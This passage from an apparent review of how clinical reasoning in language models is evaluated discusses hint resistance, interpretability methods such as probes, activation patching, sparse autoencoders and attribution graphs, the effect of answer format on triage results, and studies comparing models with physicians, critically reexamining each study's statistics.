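Suppose the walk-in clinic diagnoses pneumonia in 90% of patients who have it and in 30% of those who have an embolism. Its diagnosis triples the odds of pneumonia relative to embolism. If the findings made embolism nine times as likely as pneumonia, embolism is still three times as likely, and the model should keep its answer. If they made embolism only twice as likely, pneumonia is now more likely and the model should switch.

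This calculation also shows why copied notes are dangerous. If other doctors copy the clinic's diagnosis into two more notes, the record mentions it three times but still contains only one opinion. A model that treated the mentions as three independent opinions would multiply the odds of pneumonia by three for each one, turning odds of 9 to 1 for embolism into 3 to 1 for pneumonia.

By this standard, GPT-5.4 was right to give more weight to a guideline than to a patient's guess. The 71-point effect is harder to assess, because real guidelines don't include statements like "the answer is B". Distrusting patients can also be a mistake, since a patient who says "they told me last year that it was a clot" may be reporting the most useful fact in the case.

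Resistance to wrong hints is therefore desirable only if the model still accepts good corrections. Linzmayer and Elhadad also tested correct hints, and with them all three models chose the right answer more than 88% of the time. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) put nine frontier models under escalating pressure to abandon their diagnoses and found that a strong initial diagnosis did not guarantee that a model would keep it. The paper also introduced a form of training that nearly stopped models from changing their diagnoses. Before using a model trained this way, a hospital should test whether it still accepts a colleague's correct suggestion.

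## Looking for clinical concepts inside the model

The tests so far examine only the model's inputs and outputs, so they cannot determine whether a model that correctly diagnoses the embolism represents the clot itself or only associations between words. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's internal activations.

A language model turns each word fragment of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and uses lists of 3,584 numbers. The numbers for a given word at a given layer are called activations. Because these models process text from left to right, a word's activations can reflect only that word and the ones before it.

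### Probes: whether the information is there

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. Suppose a researcher has 500 notes about patients with embolism and 500 about patients with pneumonia. The researcher runs each note through the model, records the activations at one layer, trains the probe on half the notes and tests it on the rest. If the probe can tell the two groups apart, the activations contain information that separates them.

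The simplest version needs hardly any training. Let *A* be the embolism notes, *B* the pneumonia notes and *h*ᵢ the activations for note *i*, averaged over its words. The *difference-of-means direction* is

*v* = (1/|*A*|) Σ *h*ᵢ (over *i* in *A*) − (1/|*B*|) Σ *h*ⱼ (over *j* in *B*)

The vector *v* points from the average activations for pneumonia notes to the average for embolism notes. A new note with activations *h* gets the score *h*·*v*/‖*v*‖, which measures how far *h* lies in that direction.

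A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information, as with the slide model that encoded the hospital its slides came from. The probe may also have learned a shortcut, such as the writing style of a hospital that supplied most of the embolism notes.

### Patching and steering: whether it affects the output

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. A researcher could give the model the pneumonia version of the case, but insert the activations that the word "calf" had in the embolism version. If the diagnosis changes to embolism, those activations can affect it. Steering instead adds a direction while the model generates:

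*h*′ = *h* + α*v*/‖*v*‖

where α is the strength of the push.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues used patching to find where a model stores a patient's gender and race, in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025). They asked the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct to invent patients with various diseases. Of the sarcoidosis patients it invented, 98% were women, compared with about 64% of actual patients in the United States. The researchers took the activations of the word "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted them at each word and layer of the request in turn. The patch worked best in layer 18, at the end of the disease's name. Without scaling, it did not change the gender of the sarcoidosis patients. When the researchers doubled the strength of the patch, every sarcoidosis patient was a man, and the text remained fluent.

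Activations from "prostate cancer" had the same effect, although that prompt didn't mention men. For colon cancer, where OLMo usually wrote about men, activations from "preeclampsia" (a disorder of pregnancy) raised the share of women from 8% to 96% even at natural strength. Race was harder to locate. Patches in an early layer and in several middle layers had some effect, and patching neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

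The team then removed all gendered words from 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety and used patching to assign a gender. OLMo judged the patient to be at risk of depression 3.5 percentage points more often with the female patch than with the male one. The gap between patches for Black and white patients was 8.25 points, with the Black patch giving the higher rate, though this gap varied a lot with the wording of the question. Stating the patient's group in the prompt, as in the demographic swaps described earlier, gave differences of 3.6 and 4.3 points, so an evaluator who only wants to detect the bias can use that simpler test. Patching also changed where the correct diagnosis ranked in OLMo's lists, but the researchers tried only one case for gender and one for race, so the *p*-values (0.004 and 0.02) don't show whether the effect holds for other patients.

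A patch that works only at double strength shows that the output can respond to the information, but not how much the information matters in an ordinary run.

### Sparse autoencoders: whether it has a name

A single number in a model's activations rarely means anything on its own, because the model spreads each concept over many numbers and uses each number for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, *f*, of which only a few are active at once:

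*f* = ReLU(*W*₁*h* + *b*₁),  *h* ≈ *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction of *h* as accurate as possible while keeping most features at zero. Researchers then name each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. The name is an interpretation, and the reconstruction always loses some of the information in *h*. A named feature may also have no influence on the answer, so researchers need to remove or amplify it and check whether the answer changes.

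In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used this method to explain failures on an invariance test. They reworded yes/no questions about chest X-rays without changing the meaning and collected 158 cases in which the medical model MedGemma 4B changed its answer. The activation of one feature, number 3818 in layer 17, often differed sharply between the two wordings. The feature was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly?" (an enlarged heart) and nearly inactive for casual ones such as "Does this show a big heart?" It responded only weakly to "Any evidence of X here?", so the word "evidence" alone did not explain the difference. When the feature was active, the model was more likely to answer no.

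The researchers then subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations. On average, this undid 45% of the shift between yes and no, and in 23 of the 158 cases it restored the original answer. Setting the feature to zero for all questions reduced the flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.9%. Clamping a random feature had no effect. On X-rays from a Spanish hospital, which the researchers had not used to find the feature, the flip rate fell from 42.4% to 33.8%. This is good evidence that the tone of a question, which has no bearing on the X-ray, influences this model's answers partly through one identifiable feature. Most of the flips remained, so much of the effect must have other causes.

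A hospital could get much of the benefit without access to the model's internals. Rewriting each question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" reduced flips to 12.4% but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

The study found another example of a model giving stable answers while ignoring the patient. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma 27B flipped its answer about half as often as the 4B version (9.4% against 18.2%). But when a blank grey image replaced the X-ray, the 27B model gave the same answer 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the 4B model.

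### Attribution graphs: a path from the case to the answer

Identifying features reveals little about how one step leads to the next. An attribution graph shows which features were active for one prompt and how strongly each affected the others and the output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. They first built a more readable copy of the model, in which 30 million features stand in for its neurons. They then traced each answer back through the copy, discarded weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. Because the graphs describe the copy, they tested the graphs' predictions by changing the features in the original model.

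In one non-medical example, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so the state was an intermediate step. The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a remembered association alongside the two-step route.

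In the medical example, a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The researchers asked the model which one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. Its next most likely answer was proteinuria (protein in the urine). Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that involves high blood pressure.

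Features that respond to the word "preeclampsia" were active even though the prompt never mentioned it. Pregnancy features contributed most to this activation, followed by blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features activated features for other symptoms of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, a reasonable alternative diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the symptom features became inactive too, and the model's most likely question changed to one about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder disease.

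This is the clearest evidence so far that a language model can use a diagnosis it has not written down. An evaluator reading only the answer could not have distinguished this from a learned link between "pregnant, high blood pressure" and "visual disturbances". The features that Lindsey and colleagues describe represent findings, diseases and symptoms, but none of them represents the process by which the disease raises the blood pressure and damages the liver. In the terms used for clinicians, the graph shows the model using an illness script's enabling conditions and consequences, but not this process, which is called the fault.

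The heavy weight on pregnancy also deserves a follow-up, because preeclampsia requires pregnancy but so do many other conditions. Researchers could compare the original case with a counterfactual version in which the patient is still pregnant but has normal blood pressure, and check whether the preeclampsia features become less active.

The researchers' other medical examples were less clear. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain. Its heart failure features received input from his symptoms, as they should. The model also activated features for a blocked coronary artery, but these received only weak input from the case. The researchers could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

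Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Their copy of the model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the method doesn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to draw on. They describe the preeclampsia example as a single, brief case with textbook symptoms, and they warn against taking it as a reason to trust medical answers without human experts.

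### Organ systems in discharge notes

A more systematic search needs many patients with a label for each, which hospitals already have because coders assign a diagnosis code to every admission. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) sorted 8,617 discharge notes from a Boston hospital by main diagnosis into 17 chapters of the ICD-9 coding system, such as circulatory or respiratory diseases. They ran the notes through 11 open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and looked for sparse autoencoder features that separated each chapter's notes from all the others.

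The best single features reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. Probes that used all the activations reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models. For each chapter, the team also built a direction, which they call a concept center, by taking the difference of means over the features and converting it back into activations.

They then asked what the features respond to. For each chapter they took the ten best features and counted how many were active on different kinds of text. In the Qwen models, the averages were:

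| Text | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full notes from the right chapter | 10 |
| The name of a diagnosis alone | 2.0–2.7 |
| The chapter's title | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full notes from the neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport and food | 0–0.016 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical story rather than to its vocabulary. The low figure for neighbouring chapters is the best evidence that the features are specific, because those notes are also long and full of medical terms. But that figure is hard to reconcile with the AUCs. A feature active in every note from its own chapter and in 6% of the others would have an AUC of at least 0.94, which is higher than any in the paper. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that the ten in the first row holds "by construction", but choosing features by their AUC doesn't guarantee it.

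A larger problem is that the notes still contained their "Discharge Diagnosis" section. A model could recognise a patient with circulatory disease by reading the diagnosis, without inferring anything from the findings. The second row doesn't rule this out, since the best feature for a chapter may be one of the two or three that respond when a diagnosis is named. The directions did carry over to text from a collection of patient questions, where they kept 45 to 86% of their advantage over chance. Repeating the analysis with the diagnosis removed from the notes would be a more direct check.

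The labels are also in doubt. The published counts for the 17 chapters add up to 9,217 rather than 8,617, and the code ranges don't match the standard ones from the sense organs onwards. For instance, the codes for heart disease are listed next to "sense organs". The models received the same ranges in their prompt.

To test whether the models use these directions, the team asked them to name the chapter of each note and added the direction for the correct one. In the four Qwen models that could do the task, the probability of the right answer rose by 4 to 7 percentage points, from baselines of 38–58%. Random directions and directions for the wrong chapter did not have this effect. The Gemma models gained less than 2 points, and for two of the three largest the confidence interval included zero. The paper also reports a "chapter-specific" effect, which subtracts the effect of a random direction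 and so makes some gains look larger than they were. In one small Gemma model, the correct direction raised the probability by 0.6 points and random ones lowered it by 3.5, so most of the reported 4.1-point effect comes from the drop caused by random directions.

When three of the models wrote their own diagnoses instead, steering produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct chapters per hundred notes. Steering towards the right chapter requires knowing it beforehand. Vaidyanathan and colleagues suggest using the hospital department as a guide, but a hospital can also put the department in the prompt. On the classification task, telling the models that they were specialists in the right field raised accuracy by 2.9 to 11.2 points.

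Two other results show that a concept can be readable from a model's activations without having much effect on its answer. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the chapter was almost equally readable at every depth, but steering moved the answer about 13 times as much at some layers as at others. II-Medical-8B, a model fine-tuned for medicine, gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes, although its activations separated the chapters more clearly than any other model's.

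The team also tested whether the activations predict which answers clinicians prefer. Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones and joints with no assigned role, as the right kind of specialist, and as the wrong kind. An orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers to 38 cases without knowing which was which. The researchers had predicted that the two raters would prefer the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal activation. Leaving out ties, the prediction was right for 108 of 194 judgments (55.7%), which is not significantly better than chance. The paper emphasises the quarter of judgments with the largest differences in activation, where the prediction was right for 38 of 50 (76%). It was right for 70 of the other 144 (49%).

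The 76% may only reflect whether the answers stayed on topic. The direction measures how much a text is about bones and joints, and the model in its wrong-specialist role kept bringing up blood diseases and cancer, which the clinicians disliked. Between the answers with no role and those with the right role, which both stayed on topic, the prediction was right 48% of the time.

### Whether an organ system is a disease mechanism

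ICD-9 classes pulmonary embolism as a circulatory disease and pneumonia as a respiratory one, so these directions might well separate the two versions of the running case. But the circulatory chapter also includes heart attacks, strokes and varicose veins, and the respiratory chapter also includes collapsed lung. A model could sort notes into these chapters by recognising which department they came from. Knowing the organ system helps with diagnosis, but it is a category of disease and doesn't explain how surgery leads to a swollen calf or how a swollen calf leads to breathlessness.

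Evidence of a mechanism would have to concern the steps between the case description and the diagnosis. The Texas experiment suggests a design. The evaluator looks for features that represent a clot in a leg vein and checks that they respond in the same way to recent surgery and to a leg in plaster, which lead to a clot by much the same process. The evaluator then suppresses those features without changing the text. If the model works through the disease process, it should become less confident of an embolism but still recognise that the patient had surgery. Replacing the clot features with those for a skin infection of the leg should make it explain the calf symptoms differently and propose another cause for the breathlessness. None of the studies described here included such a test.

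### A probe that did better than its model

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a large gap between what a model encodes and what it does. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B 400 patient messages and case descriptions. Physicians had judged that 144 of these contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an emergency. The model recommended urgent action for 65 of the 144 (45%), while a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers concluded that the model has near-perfect knowledge but fails to act on it, and they put the gap at 53 percentage points.

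The probe may have been using a shortcut of its own. Half of the cases were descriptions written by a physician and half were real messages about Medicaid patients. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. Since the AUROC counts correctly ranked pairs of one hazard and one harmless case, it helps to sort the pairs by source:

| Hazard | Harmless case | Share of pairs (%) |
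|---|---|---|
| Physician-written | Real message | 67.3 |
| Physician-written | Physician-written | 24.3 |
| Real message | Real message | 6.1 |
| Real message | Physician-written | 2.2 |

A probe that detected only the source would rank the first group correctly, the two middle groups at chance and the last group incorrectly. Its AUROC would be 0.673 + (0.243 + 0.061)/2, or about 0.83, even though it detected no clinical concept.

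Basu and colleagues do not report how the probe did within each source, which would show how much its performance depends on the source of the text. But its overall AUROC of 0.982 means that it ranked only 1.8% of pairs wrongly. Even if all of those were pairs of two physician-written cases, it would have ranked about 92% of such pairs correctly, so the source of the text can't be the whole explanation.

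Other features of the text might explain the probe's high score. The probe already scored 0.964 at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the words, and the researchers averaged the activations over the whole text. A probe at that layer can detect little more than which words are present. It scored nearly as well there as at layer 23, which suggests that most of the hazards can be identified from vocabulary alone. A simple control would be to train the same kind of classifier on word counts, without a language model. If that classifier also reached 0.96, the probe's score would be better evidence of how people write about hazards than of what Qwen has learned about them.

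The 53-point gap isn't meaningful because it subtracts a sensitivity, the share of hazards caught at one threshold, from an AUROC, which measures ranking across all thresholds. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. At layer 23, the probe classified 385 of the 400 cases correctly (96%), and the model classified 281 correctly (70%). Even if all 15 of the probe's mistakes were missed hazards, it would have caught 129 of the 144 hazards (90%).

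Part of the remaining difference comes from how the team scored the replies. A program searched them for phrases such as "call 911" or "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. Scored with a better list of phrases, the model caught 73% of the hazards. The definition of a hazard also matters, because 21 of the 144 concerned privacy, and advice to seek urgent care would be odd for those. The probe was trained on physicians' labels that counted them as hazards, but the model did not have those labels.

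### Four attempts to correct the model

Basu and colleagues also tried four methods of using the internal information to improve answers. One used a second model, Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can switch on or off. The other three used Qwen. One of these clamped autoencoder features, and two added a difference-of-means direction pointing from the hazards the model had missed to those it had caught. The paper calls one of these last two methods activation patching, but it is steering as defined above. The table gives the best result for each method, with controls.

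| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 hazard features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
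| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing the hazard concepts in Steerling worked no better than changing random ones. Steering Qwen helped, but it left about three quarters of the missed hazards uncorrected. Even this result may be optimistic, because the paper doesn't describe testing the directions on a separate set of cases. It also doesn't report how steering affected the 256 harmless cases, where a push towards "urgent" would be expected to cause false alarms.

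The autoencoder's complete lack of effect is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. No ready-made one existed for this model, so the team trained their own on the words of the same 400 cases. It was hardly sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active for each word, compared with about 77 in the one used for *PSF-Med*. Clamping 20 features may therefore have changed very little. The researchers suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but an intervention too weak to affect the output would give the same result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had this problem when an intervention strength that worked on a Qwen model did almost nothing to a Gemma model, whose activations are much larger. They recommend scaling the strength to each model and always reporting how many answers changed at all.

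If the probe holds up on new cases from a single source, a hospital could use it without steering the model. Basu and colleagues suggest running it alongside the model to flag doubtful cases and send them to a person.

### Tracing triage errors to the answer format

The answer format can affect triage results as well as exam scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in 2026 that ChatGPT Health, tested on structured triage cases, rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested 11 model configurations on similar cases in six formats and found no stable rate of such errors.

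Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the source of the format effect inside three open models. They gave each model 60 cases twice, once with an instruction to choose one of four urgency levels by letter and once without it, leaving the model to answer freely. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases with the letters and 71.7% without. The larger Gemma 3 12B did better with letters, scoring 81.7% with them and 71.7% without. Qwen3-8B also did somewhat better with letters, but the difference was not significant.

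The small Gemma model's difficulty had a lot to do with which letter stood for which level. When the researchers tried all the other possible ways of assigning the letters to the four levels, its average accuracy rose to 69.8%. In nearly all the cases it got wrong only when answering with letters, it chose a visit in a few weeks when the right answer was a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

Probes on the activations over the case description predicted whether the patient needed emergency care, with AUCs of 0.95 to 1.00 in both formats. At the last word before the answer, the AUC was about 0.87 for the small Gemma model, 0.80 to 0.84 for the larger one, and no better than chance for Qwen. The most active features at that word mostly concerned the multiple-choice instructions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the format probably affects how the model selects its answer rather than how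 it processes the case.

In the half of this comparison that covered the case description, the activations had to be the same in both formats, because the instructions came after the case and activations at a word can't reflect later words. The researchers acknowledge this. Putting the instructions first would test whether they change how the model processes the case, but the team used that arrangement only to predict which answers would flip.

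The fall in the AUC before the answer is more informative, but it doesn't show what caused the errors. When the researchers suppressed or steered the features linked to the format, at most 2 of the 60 answers changed, so they describe their findings as correlates. They plan to patch activations between the two formats next.

### Who can run these tests

All these methods require access to a model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't give their customers. Ahsan and colleagues started from biases that others had measured in GPT-4 but had to use OLMo to study them. Lindsey and colleagues could examine a commercial model because they worked for the company that made it. The other studies used open models with at most 30 billion parameters.

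A hospital with an open model can do much of this itself. Developers have published autoencoders for the Gemma and Qwen families, and Ahsan and colleagues needed only two data-centre graphics processors. Attribution graphs take more labour. Lindsey and colleagues say an experienced person needs one or two hours to understand a graph when the method works, plus further experiments to confirm that understanding. Attribution graphs are therefore practical for a few dozen cases but not for thousands.

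For a closed model, a hospital can ask the provider to run the tests on cases the hospital chooses and to report failures as well as successes. An open model is a poor substitute, since even the two Gemma models, from the same family, responded to the answer format in opposite ways.

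## Comparing the model with clinicians, and clinicians with and without it

When a model fails a reasoning test, it may lack something that doctors have, the cases may be hard for everybody, or the answer key may be wrong. To find out which, an evaluator has to give the same cases to clinicians. Physicians, for example, averaged only 66% on Kim's questions about inflexible reasoning.

### Findings that mislead doctors

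Between 2010 and 2017, Silvia Mamede, Henk Schmidt and colleagues ran five experiments designed to lead medical residents to the wrong diagnosis. In *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* (2024), Schmidt, Rotgans and Mamede gave the same cases to two early ChatGPT models and compared the models with the 265 residents. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Experiment and version | Residents | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
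|---|---|---|---|
| 2014: no misleading findings | 54 | 58 | 50 |
| 2014: misleading findings at the start | 39 | 25 | 33 |
| 2014: misleading findings at the end | 44 | 34 | 33 |
| 2017, first study: neutral patient | 64 | 67 | 67 |
| 2017, first study: disruptive patient | 54 | 50 | 67 |
| 2017, second study: neutral patient | 51 | 63 | 63 |
| 2017, second study: disruptive patient | 41 | 50 | 50 |
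| 2010: no similar case beforehand | 55 | 75 | 25 |
| 2010: similar case beforehand | 39 | 75 | 25 |
| 2014, Wikipedia study: unrelated article beforehand | 70 | 50 | not tested |
| 2014, Wikipedia study: article on a similar disease beforehand | 56 | 50 | not tested |

In the first experiment in the table, the researchers added findings that strongly suggest a different disease. In one case, they made a patient with stomach cancer a smoker who took anti-inflammatory painkillers and whose father had had a stomach ulcer, and some residents diagnosed an ulcer. When such findings came at the start of the case, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 33 points. The residents' accuracy fell by 15 points, so at most 18 points of GPT-4's drop could reflect a weakness specific to it.

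Even those 18 points are uncertain, because the difference between GPT-4 and the residents was not statistically significant. The five experiments used only 42 cases in total, too few to rule out a substantial difference, so Schmidt and colleagues go too far in calling the two equivalent in accuracy.

The added findings were not irrelevant either, since smoking and painkillers make an ulcer more likely. The experiments with disruptive patients are closer to an invariance test. They presented the same patient either as neutral or as aggressive, distrustful or contemptuous. When the patient was disruptive, residents scored 10 points lower in both studies, and GPT-4 scored 17 points lower in the first and 13 in the second. Schmidt and colleagues suspect that the model took the behaviour for a symptom, which is sometimes reasonable because an infection can make a patient confused and aggressive.

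In the remaining experiments, the misleading material came before the case. Residents' accuracy fell by 14 to 16 points when they had just assessed a similar-looking patient or read about a similar disease, while GPT-4's did not change. So testing only one of them would have given the wrong impression of what misleads the other.

Distractions also have a cumulative effect on doctors. In *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?*, 25 physicians watched recorded consultations and were more likely to miss key data when two complicating factors were present, such as limited English and emotional outbursts.

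### How far a new finding should move a diagnosis

A flip rate records only whether a finding changes the diagnosis. In script concordance testing, which medical schools have used for decades, the test taker reads a short case and a possible diagnosis, then judges how much a new finding raises or lowers the likelihood of that diagnosis. Experts often disagree about this, so the score measures agreement with a panel of experts, as Fournier, Demeester and Charlin explain in *Script Concordance Tests* (2008).

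Suppose the case is a breathless patient who may have an embolism, and the new finding is a swollen calf. Of ten panel members, six answer "much more likely", three "somewhat more likely" and one "no change". In the usual scoring, the most popular answer earns one point, and the others earn points in proportion to their votes (here 0.5 and 0.17). A doctor who answered like a randomly chosen member of this panel would score, on average,

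0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.17 ≈ 0.77

We should therefore not expect an expert to score 100%. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reports that, on a test for cancer specialists, medical students averaged 52%, residents 71% and specialists 77%.

In 2025, McCoy and colleagues published a test of this kind for language models in *NEJM AI*. They used 750 questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased, to compare ten models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. o1-preview scored 58.2%, DeepSeek-R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. The models matched or beat students on several collections but fell short of senior residents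 and attending physicians.

The models trained to reason chose the extreme answers too often. PcMED Project takes this as a sign that training a model to explain its thinking step by step may make it less flexible. An earlier version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, seemed to support that, because GPT-4o beat o1-preview. But o3, which is also trained to reason at length, came first in the later version.

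A model can score low because it interprets a finding correctly but uses the scale differently from the panel, answering "much more likely" when the panel prefers "somewhat more likely", or because it misinterprets the finding and answers "less likely". McCoy and colleagues also found that models changed their estimates when new information should have made no difference, an error that invariance tests are designed to detect. Reporting these errors separately would make the scores more useful.

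### A failure rate above 80%

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case unfolds in stages. The model first gives a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases worth considering, then chooses tests, makes a final diagnosis and plans treatment. At each stage, it has to select every correct option from a list.

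The models did best on the final diagnosis, but their failure rates on the differential diagnosis were often above 80%. Rao and colleagues conclude that language models lack the reasoning needed for safe clinical use and settle on a single answer too early.

The failure rate is the share of questions that a model did not answer *fully* correctly, so missing one disease or including one too many counts as a failure. If a question has *m* options and the model judges each one correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, its chance of a fully correct answer is *q*^*m*. With ten options and *q* = 0.85, that chance is about 20%, so the model would fail about 80% of the questions. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows that a model can fail most questions while judging most options correctly.

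The study's accuracy scores, which evidently give partial credit, also show a weakness in differential diagnosis, but a far smaller one than the failure rate suggests. Every model averaged between 81% and 90% accuracy across all stages. In a statistical model of the scores, differential diagnosis was about 21 points below final diagnosis.

Rao and colleagues also introduce a summary score, PrIME-LLM. They plot a model's accuracy at the five types of question on a radar chart and measure the area inside the line, as a fraction of the largest possible area. This works out as

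(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

where *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the five accuracies. If they are all equal, the score is simply the accuracy squared. Rao and colleagues count it as an advantage that PrIME-LLM separates the models more widely than accuracy does, but squaring alone turns a range of 0.81 to 0.90 into one of 0.66 to 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

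The researchers left optional reasoning settings switched off, so some models could probably have done better. They also had no clinicians answer the questions, and they say the study was not designed to compare models with people. In an announcement from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*, the senior researcher Marc Succi nevertheless says that differential diagnosis underlies an "art of medicine" that AI cannot currently replicate. To support that claim, the study would have needed to score doctors under the same all-or-nothing rule.

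### Studies in which the model beat physicians

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* the same month. They tested two OpenAI models from 2024, o1-preview and, in one experiment, the finished o1, on six kinds of task and compared the results with scores from hundreds of physicians.

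On 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, o1-preview included the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities 78.3% of the time and ranked it first 52% of the time. Its accuracy was 79.8% on cases published before its training data ended and 73.5% on later ones. That difference was not significant, so memorisation probably doesn't explain much of the result. On five cases about treatment decisions, o1-preview's median score was 89%, compared with 41% for physicians using GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources.

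The most realistic experiment used the records of 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two attending physicians listed possible diagnoses based on the record. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from a model. The table shows how many lists contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

| Point in care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
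|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 51 of 76 | 42 of 76 | 38 of 76 |
| Seen by the emergency doctor | 55 of 76 | 47 of 76 | 40 of 76 |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 62 of 76 | 60 of 76 | 53 of 76 |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when the record contains the least information, and had shrunk to two patients over the better physician by the time of admission. Brodeur and colleagues see the triage lead as a strength, since decisions are most urgent then. But when there are few findings, it matters more to know which diseases usually cause a complaint, so part of the lead may come from knowing base rates well rather than from making better use of the patient's findings.

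The two April papers report conflicting results on differential diagnosis, largely because they score it differently. Suppose the answer key for the embolism case lists embolism, pneumonia, pneumothorax and pericarditis, and a model names all four plus a heart attack. Rao and colleagues would count that as a failure. Brodeur and colleagues would give it full marks because the list contains the right diagnosis. A model that tends to write long lists will therefore score badly in the first study and well in the second, even though its reasoning is the same.

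allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, makes a similar objection to the treatment cases. Their scoring system adds up points for 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests, so an answer that lists everything earns most of the points. This is a good reason to distrust the size of the gap between 89% and 34%. It applies less to the first-place diagnoses on the journal cases, where a long list doesn't help.

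The paper also reports that the model did not identify significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. On six older cases that had never been made public, the model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources, but with so few cases the difference was not significant.

Google's diagnostic model AMIE also listed the correct diagnosis more often than unassisted physicians did, across more than 300 of the same journal's cases. NEJM Clinician reports that the physicians had the patients' test results, while AMIE had only the history.

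None of these comparisons shows which details the models relied on, because nobody edited the cases. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* comes closer by classifying the errors behind 928 wrong answers that seven models gave on difficult cases with digestive symptoms. Missing knowledge explained almost none of the errors made by the best models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o had ignored key clues in 72.9% of its errors, and Claude had misinterpreted them in 54.7%.

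### Whether a doctor notices the model's mistakes

A doctor who reads a model's output might catch any errors caused by shortcuts, and regulators often count on this. But doctors may also accept a machine's advice too readily, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

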